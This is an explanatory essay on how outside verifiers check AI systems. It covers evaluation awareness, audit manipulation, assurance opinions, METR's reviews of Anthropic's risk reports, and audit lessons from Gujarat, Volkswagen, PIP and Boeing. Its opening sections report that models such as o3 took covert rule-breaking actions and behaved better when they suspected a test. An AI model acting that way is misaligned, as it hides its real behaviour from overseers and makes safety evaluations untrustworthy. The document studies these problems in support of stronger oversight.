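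A model may recognise a test when asked without changing its behaviour because of it. Some of the best evidence that models do change their behaviour comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers raised or lowered this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving better because they thought they were being tested.

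The easiest check is to read a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model can't recognise a test. In the AISI study of sabotage, Souly and colleagues found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could distinguish tests from real use when asked.

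Verifiers therefore also look for changes in behaviour. One method is to run two versions of the same task that differ only in how much they look like a test, as Transluce did by changing the user's apparent identity. If the model fails more often in the more realistic version, the verifier should report that version's failure rate and treat it as a minimum. A verifier with access to the model's internals can also suppress activity associated with recognising tests. Anthropic did this for its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This evidence is useful, but altering a model's internals may also change its behaviour in unrelated ways.

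The most direct method is to compare test results with ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot fails 60 of 30,000 tests (0.2%), and reviewers then find 100 failures in 5,000 randomly chosen real conversations (2%). The verifier does not yet know why the rates differ, since customers may ask harder questions than those in the test. Running the customers' questions through the test set-up would help show whether this explains the gap. For rare or catastrophic harms, such as help with a weapon, this comparison is not possible, and the verifier has to rely mainly on realistic tests.

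### When the developer adapts its answers

A company can also design a product to behave well during tests. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

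A theoretical result shows that AI makes a mismatch between tested behaviour and behaviour in use harder to rule out. A simple hiring tool might use only an applicant's years of experience, with a single cut-off. If it rejects someone with four years and accepts someone with five, the verifier knows how it treats almost everybody, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to learn a great deal. A large model has no such simple rule and can treat two nearly identical applicants differently, so the verifier can infer very little from its answers about 1,000 applicants about how it treats the rest.

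*Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) considers a developer who can change the model after it has answered the verifier's questions, as long as its answers to those questions stay the same. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions does better than random sampling at estimating a quantity such as the gap between two groups' selection rates. Its experiments confirm that models with greater capacity are harder to audit robustly. Even a random sample is useful only if the developer handles the verifier's questions the same way as other users' questions.

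In a later paper, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), several of the same researchers asked whether a verifier could do better if it already knew some of the right answers. Suppose the verifier of the nursing tool has its own set of applicants whose licences and skills it has checked. A developer that alters its answers to make the selection rates look equal will have to get some of these applicants wrong, and too many errors will reveal the manipulation. The method limits how much unfairness a developer can hide, but the developer can still hide some. It also fails if the verifier uses a public data set, because the developer can prepare for those cases.

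These results are a reason to prefer evidence that the developer produced before it knew what the verifier would ask. A commitment to the weights, published before the verifier draws its questions, stops the developer from later substituting another model undetected, provided the verifier can check which model is running. Records of past decisions are even better, where they exist. A verifier can draw 2,000 applications at random from last year's log, compare the recorded decisions with what the tool does now, and ask the developer to explain any differences. It must first check that the log is complete, perhaps by asking some applicants what decision they received.

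If the product is public, the verifier can test it as an ordinary customer, much as the researchers in West Virginia did, using accounts the developer does not know about.

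## Reaching and publishing a conclusion

When a verifier finishes gathering evidence, it has test results, interview notes and usually a list of things it requested but never received. It must turn these into a conclusion that a hospital or a regulator can act on. To do this, it compares the evidence with each criterion, judges how much any shortfall matters, identifies what it could not examine, and decides how to word the conclusion.

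### From results to a finding

The nursing tool may wrongly reject at most 1% of licensed nurses. Suppose it rejects 18 of the 2,000 in the verifier's sample, or 0.9%. A tool with a true error rate slightly above 1% could easily do as well by chance, so this result doesn't show that the tool meets the requirement. With 12 or fewer errors, the verifier could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and with 29 or more, that it is above 1%. With 13 to 28 errors, the verifier could conclude neither, so it needs a third verdict besides "met" and "not met", such as "not shown". Since the developer is making the claim, it seems fair that the developer should not get the benefit of the doubt and should pay for a larger sample if it wants a more definite verdict.

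The verifier then judges how much a shortfall matters. Accountants call an error material if it could reasonably be expected to change what a reader decides. If the 18 rejected nurses have nothing in common, a hospital may not mind. But if 15 of them are among the 100 nurses in the sample licensed in one region, the tool rejects 15% of that group, and a hospital in that region should not use it, even though the overall figure is still 0.9%. A misprinted date in the instructions may breach a criterion without affecting anybody's decision.

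Some problems affect more than one finding. If the developer's log of past applications turns out to be incomplete, every figure the verifier drew from it is in doubt, including the favourable ones.

The verifier must also report what it could not check. AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. AISI's other work was still evidence about GPT-5.5, so Transformer went a little too far in concluding that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. But a verifier in this position should give no finding on the final configuration, and should say so next to its results rather than in an appendix.

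### Levels of assurance and forms of opinion

Accountants have standard wording for these situations that other verifiers can borrow. Their international standard for checking things other than accounts, ISAE 3000, has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not a guarantee, the verifier does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively, such as "In our opinion, the developer ran the required test before every release this year."

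For limited assurance, the verifier does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a greater risk of being wrong. It states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that suggests the developer skipped a required test." Readers can easily mistake this for a statement that the developer ran every required test. The negative conclusion might rest on two interviews and the company's own summary, so the verifier should describe its work in the same paragraph. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels make a similar distinction, but they sort audits by access as well as effort.

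The verifier also has to choose a form of opinion, and there are four.

| Opinion | When the verifier gives it | Example for the nursing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The criteria are met in all material respects | "Version 4.2 met all eight published criteria." |
| Qualified | A material breach or gap in the evidence affects only part of the conclusion | "Version 4.2 met the criteria, except that it rejected 15% of nurses licensed in one region." |
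| Adverse | Breaches are material and so widespread that an exception would not cover them | "Version 4.2 does not meet the criteria. It failed five of the eight, including both limits on wrong decisions." |
| Disclaimed | The verifier lacks the evidence for an opinion, and the gap could affect the whole conclusion | "The developer's log was incomplete, so we express no opinion on version 4.2." |

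A disclaimed opinion sounds milder than an adverse one, so a developer that expects an adverse opinion might withhold evidence or discard logs to receive a disclaimer instead. The verifier should therefore state whether the missing evidence never existed or the developer had it and refused to hand it over.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

Verifiers of frontier models rarely use these forms. METR, for example, explains its conclusions in ordinary prose, which lets its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports convey things a standard opinion would not.

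In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic supported this judgement with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or more occasional misalignment. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

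METR answered on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had by then given other METR staff. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented and kept all their conclusions.

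Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

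Both findings can be true, just as a bridge can be sound even if the engineer's calculations do not prove it. METR's opinion would have been unfavourable if it had been asked only about Anthropic's argument, and mildly reassuring if it had been asked only about the risk. Readers need both answers, and a single standard opinion would have given them only one.

METR accepted the argument based on the model's limited ability, which is likely to be the first to become outdated. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but a conclusion based on limited ability stops applying as soon as a much more capable model arrives.

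In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR judged the conclusion separately from Anthropic's evidence for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published an updated review alongside the original and recommended the original, which let readers see what Anthropic had got wrong before the outside review.

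### The November estimate and its missing evidence

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the next assessment, which examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI helping with the research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

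METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of this index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain that was.

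Much of this caution did not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in its summary line that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without giving a range or mentioning well-specified tasks. A verifier should expect such omissions and put the range in the first sentence of its conclusion, since many people will read no further.

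Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's redactions covered most of METR's best evidence and removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because if rapid AI research is dangerous, it would make little sense for a report on the danger to help other companies speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive decided any particular redaction.

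### What a reader can conclude

A developer can bias a verifier's estimate by withholding evidence from the verifier, but not by withholding it only from the public. If METR saw ten measurements and Anthropic let it publish three, readers cannot check METR's estimate, but it still reflects all ten. If Anthropic had shown METR only three favourable measurements, the estimate would be wrong, and METR might never find out.

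Both kinds of withholding occurred in this assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so readers have no expert judgement to rely on for that subject.

METR does give the reader a conclusion about the speed of progress. From the benchmark figures alone, progress appears to have accelerated by anywhere from a little to nearly threefold. METR's narrower estimate, and its guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, depend on evidence the public cannot see. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different figure. Because METR was well placed to judge, its estimate deserves much more weight than a guess, but much less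 than a result that others can reproduce.

How far to trust a reviewer depends on what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of the company's models, which it mostly used to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also pointed out that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Readers can take these pressures into account because METR disclosed them, though disclosure does not remove them.

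Even so, an outsider who reads the full version can catch things the public would miss. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. It is hard to see how publishing that uncertainty could have helped a competitor. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

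A verifier can reduce the damage from redactions by publishing two conclusions, one from all the evidence and one from the public evidence alone. METR came close to this in May, when it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the company's evidence. In November, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If the two conclusions differ greatly, a regulator, or a second verifier bound by the same confidentiality rules, should examine the withheld evidence.

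### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act prescribes the form of the auditor's opinion. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether each company meets many duties, including those on advertising archives, the software that recommends posts and videos, and risk assessment. They must reach reasonable assurance and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

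The first reports appeared in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a specialist in checking algorithms.

Negative overall opinions were common, but they are less informative than they seem, because under the Commission's audit rules a single negative finding on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform has 50 duties and a 95% chance of satisfying its auditor on each, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding a negative opinion is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A platform with one late notice could receive the same overall opinion as one that ignores half the act, so readers have to look at the findings on individual duties.

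Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An accountancy firm has understandable reasons not to contradict a regulator during a case, but this leaves the public without an independent opinion on the subjects where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

After the audit, a platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version, but it must give the Commission the complete reports and its reasons for each removal. This is stricter than the Illinois law on frontier developers, which gives officials no clear right to an unredacted audit.

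The audits have had less visible effect than the Commission's own investigations. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, over X's paid blue ticks, advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The Commission had opened that case two years earlier, almost a year before any audit was public.

Researchers had predicted some of the weaknesses. In *Taming the Few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that a few platforms and a few large audit firms would come to depend on each other. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann argued that traditional auditors' standard procedures and tight timetables could crowd out more ambitious technical methods. The rules also require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks the platform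 uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can look for better ones, but if it adopts the platform's reading of a vague duty, such as the duty to reduce risks "effectively", a positive finding shows mainly that the platform met its own standard.

### What a useful report contains

A reader who was not involved in the verification should be able to tell from the report what the verifier checked and how far to trust the findings. The table lists the minimum a report should contain, with invented entries for the nursing tool.

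| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2, default settings, with the hash of the model file |
| Dates | Tested 3–21 March, report signed 9 April |
| Access | The tool, a year's log of applications and two engineers. The developer refused access to the training data. |
| Methods | 2,000 applications drawn at random, the grading rule, and the eight criteria with their limits |
| Funding and ties | The developer paid a fixed fee in advance, and the verifier does no other work for it |
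| Limits | Not tested on scanned documents or applications in other languages |
| Redactions | One paragraph on how the tool detects forged licences, which does not affect any finding |
| Disagreements | The developer disputes four of the 18 errors, and one of the two recruiters agrees with it |
| Expiry | 9 October, or any change to the model, whichever comes first |

METR's September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) illustrates several of these items. METR disclosed that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. The assessment relied largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's own tests took place over ten business days. From these details, readers can tell that the summary is closer to a check of Anthropic's evidence than to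 an independent investigation.

A statement about redactions is useful even when little has been redacted, because without one readers can't tell a complete report from one with unmarked deletions. METR's review of four companies in early 2026 began with a notice that, unless otherwise indicated, no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions.

Verifiers seem more likely to leave out an expiry date than any other item, because the developer wants to cite the report for as long as possible and the verifier does not want its work to look temporary.

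### Publication and secrecy

The main reason to publish verification reports is that outsiders can catch mistakes. Chris Rudge could spot the invented references in Deloitte's Australian report only because the government had published it. A verifier that knows its competitors will read its methods also has a reason to be careful. And if reports stay private, developers can commission several and show customers only the most favourable one.

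Some details should stay secret, such as the prompts that got a chatbot to explain nerve agents, test questions that the verifier will use again, and hiring results for very small groups. If the law makes every bad result public but does not require checks, companies may also avoid checking their systems. Employers in New York had some reason to avoid checks even though the law required an audit.

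Most of these problems concern the evidence rather than the conclusion. A developer rarely has a good reason to hide the version tested, the criteria, the verdict on each, or the list of what it refused to show. A sensible default is to publish all of that, give a regulator the full evidence, and make the developer justify each redaction to an outside party. For voluntary checks, the developer should have to agree to publication before it knows the result.

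### A seal or a reasoned report

Few people will read these reports. A small employer choosing a hiring tool has no statistician and would like a seal that means the tool is acceptable. Seals work reasonably well for simple, unchanging products such as kettles.

A seal also leaves out most of what the verifier learned. A tool that wrongly rejects 0.1% of licensed nurses and one that wrongly rejects 0.6% could both pass the test against the 1% limit and receive the same seal. Developers have little reason to improve a tool once it has passed, and the seal tends to stay on a website after the version that earned it has been replaced.

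For hiring tools, a seal could still be useful if it covered a few numerical criteria and linked to a page with the version, the figures for each group and the expiry date. The employer could check the date and version in a minute, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could read the rest. A seal for a frontier model would be much harder to justify. METR concluded in October that the risk was probably low, for a reason that might not last, and that the developer's own argument did not prove it. A seal could not convey those qualifications, and a company that received one would have a strong incentive to keep displaying it long after METR's reason no longer held.

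## Keeping verifiers independent and competent

A developer that chooses and pays its verifier can also replace it, so a verifier that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to settle close calls in the developer's favour. It may do so without being consciously dishonest. Conflict-of-interest rules often require only disclosure of this pressure. An experiment in India tested what happens when someone other than the audited party chooses and pays the auditor.

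### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, when an honest one at a typical plant cost about $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

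Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution board (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
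3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers also had the colleges remeasure some plants under the old system, which the auditors did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

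The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the pool paid them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because plants slightly over a limit had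 less reason to fear an honest audit. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the board often threatened to close it or cut off its power, but it rarely did either to plants slightly over.

The four changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Some cheating continued. Auditors in the new system still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

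The board approved changes based on the trial in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials cannot choose them either.

### What could be copied for AI

Hiring tools are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's plants. There are many employers and many competent statisticians, and anyone with the applicants' records can recalculate a selection rate cheaply. A city could assign auditors at random, collect a fixed fee from each employer and repeat some of the audits.

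It would not have to repeat many audits. In the earlier example, a city that repeats 60 of 3,000 audits a year repeats a given employer's audit about once in 50 years. But an audit firm with 50 clients has about a 64% chance each year of having at least one of its audits repeated. Random repeats therefore put much more pressure on the audit firm than on any single employer, provided the city keeps a record for each firm.

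Paying verifiers for accuracy is harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges used the same instruments and standard procedures, whereas the Singaporean and South Korean institutes sometimes got very different success rates from the same AI tests. Docking a laboratory's pay for a gap like that could punish honest work. For some questions, such as whether a frontier model would resist human control, nobody knows the right answer to check the verifier's against. If pay depended on agreement with a second expert, verifiers would learn to predict that expert's opinion. Models with planted faults are a better basis for accuracy pay, because the organiser knows the right answer.

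Random assignment also requires verifiers who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. A frontier developer might have only three or four suitable verifiers, each with a different speciality, and a new one would need weeks to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. For frontier AI, a regulator could choose from a short list and keep the same team for about three years.

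### How outside checks failed elsewhere

TÜV Rheinland, the certifier that missed the industrial silicone in Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) breast implants, maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). A patient who sued in Germany said TÜV had made only eight visits in ten years and announced all of them in advance (Simmons & Simmons, *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*).

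The fraud was visible in records open to the auditors. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, noted that these records showed PIP buying too little approved gel for the implants it made, and none in 2004. The auditors also found large, recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP.

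A verifier of a frontier developer could compare quantities in the same way. If a company discloses training runs that account for 60% of the computing power it paid for, the verifier should ask what the rest was used for. Evaluators who work inside AI companies risk the same growing closeness. Chiodo told Krywko that such auditors get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends.

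The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft makers to do certification work on its behalf, and it delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. During development, Boeing made a flight-control program called MCAS considerably more powerful. One faulty sensor could make MCAS push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional committee found that in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did FAA work said they had perceived undue pressure.

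The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which changes mattered. A verifier depends on the developer in the same way if it learns only of the model updates the developer thinks are important. It should have the full log of changes and decide for itself which ones matter.

Credit-rating agencies failed because their customers could shop around. Before 2008, a bank could show a planned mortgage security to several agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. In another study, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, but the agency sold the less accurate ratings. A verifier can reduce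 this danger by separating the people who win contracts from those who write conclusions. In 2008, New York's attorney general got agencies to agree that customers would pay upfront, so that the fee no longer depended on the rating.

### What inspectors find when they check auditors

Since the Enron scandal, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the firms that audit American public companies, the largest every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The table shows this deficiency rate for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The earlier figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

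| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four deficiency rate | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other auditors did worse, with 2025 rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

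A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts, and that inspectors concentrate on risky cases. The centre represents the audit profession, but both points are fair. Still, audit firms are registered with a regulator and work to detailed, decades-old standards. AI verifiers have neither advantage, so inspectors would probably find at least as many gaps in their evidence.

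The sharp fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains it at 1 in 14,000. Auditors may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and sharply cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings confidentially before publication. When results improved a year earlier, the PCAOB published a staff study of the reasons, but this time it offered no explanation. The post describes its suspicion as speculative, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the draft findings are secret.

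An overseer of AI verifiers could avoid some of this doubt by publishing how many findings it dropped between draft and final report, and by having a second verifier redo some of the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that many of the overseer's board members should come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments should appoint and remove the members. Involving several governments would make it harder for one of them to weaken inspections by replacing the board.

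### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers choosing a lenient verifier | Few verifiers can assess frontier models |
| Pooled fees | Developers using payment as leverage | Somebody has to set the budget |
| Rotation | Friendship between verifier and client | Each new verifier has to learn the company's systems |
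| Employment bans | Leniency towards a future employer | They shrink an already small pool of experts |
| Repeat audits | Careless or invented findings | The second verifier needs the same access |
| Published track records | Verifiers hiding past mistakes | Each verifier has few cases to judge it by |
| Liability | Carelessness | Lawsuits are slow, and small verifiers cannot pay |
| Insurance | Underestimating risk | An insurer's loss stops at the policy limit |
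| Licence withdrawal | Bad verifiers staying in business | Somebody has to catch them first |

Rotation and the threat of decertification did not keep auditors honest under Gujarat's old system. A plant had to change its audit firm after three years, but it also chose the next one, so any firm still benefited from a reputation for leniency. Decertification was a severe penalty, but auditors had little reason to fear it while nobody repeated their measurements. Both remedies would probably work better if combined with repeat audits and the assignment of auditors to plants.

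Pooled fees need not cost much. If ten frontier developers each needed a $2 million audit every year, the total would be $20 million. That is 0.4% of their combined revenue even if each earned only $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law. Protecting the pool from budget cuts is harder. Fees from public companies and brokers fund most of the PCAOB's work, but the SEC could cut the PCAOB's budget. A law could reduce this risk by fixing the levy for several years at a time.

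Brundage and colleagues also list payment by insurers or by large business customers. They do not recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat, but they want to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

A long ban on moving between developers and verifiers would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. California's AB 1405 restricts moves from a developer to its auditor, but legislators removed the ban on moves in the other direction. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions instead of leading the audit. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They also favour having the lead auditor sign the findings personally, which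 has improved results in financial auditing.

Published track records need a lot of data to be a reliable guide to quality. The PCAOB (2026) counted 8 deficient audits out of 64 at KPMG and, in a separate report (PCAOB, 2026), 3 out of 64 at Deloitte. KPMG's rate is more than twice Deloitte's, but chance could easily produce such a difference. A frontier verifier that does three audits a year would need decades to build up a record as long as one year of KPMG's, so its results on planted faults would be more informative.

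The PIP case shows how slowly courts can settle a certifier's liability. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. A French court held TÜV liable in 2013, and the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. In 2021 the same appeals court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour de cassation ruled on several of the cases in 2023. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns that certifiers can no longer count on a manufacturer's fraud as a defence if a thorough inspection would have exposed it.

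That principle should make large certifiers more careful. But a non-profit with 30 employees might close long before any judgment, or refuse to examine the most dangerous models, where an outside check is most valuable. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors partly in response to this problem.

Insurers have a direct financial interest in accurate findings, but only up to the amount they cover. If an insurer covers a developer for $100 million and an accident would cost $10 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the ordinary risks of using AI and less well for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

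### Competition and shopping for leniency

Supporters of competition, including Hadfield and Clark in their proposal for private regulators, expect it to produce cheaper and better methods. Verifiers that use different methods are also less likely to miss the same problems. A reputation for honesty can be worth money too, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices even in Gujarat's old market.

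Most buyers in that market did not want accuracy, so auditors competed on price, and the easiest way to cut costs was to skip the measurements.

Shopping around can produce a misleading result even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a chatbot has a serious fault and each of five verifiers has a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the others. A developer that hires one of them has a 20% chance of a clean report, but a developer that secretly hires all five has a 67% chance of getting at least one, which it can publish while withholding the rest. A public register that lists every engagement before the work starts would expose this, especially if the developer had to explain each missing report. Published track records would not stop developers from shopping around, because they could use the records to find the verifier that misses the most faults.

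Who chooses the verifier matters most. A developer will often prefer a lenient one, while a hospital buying a diagnostic tool mostly wants an accurate assessment. A regulator could instead assign the work, giving more to the verifiers that find the most planted faults with the fewest false alarms. Verifiers could still compete to invent better methods, but leniency would no longer win them clients.

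### People, prices and dependence on developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum were in Britain or the United States. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

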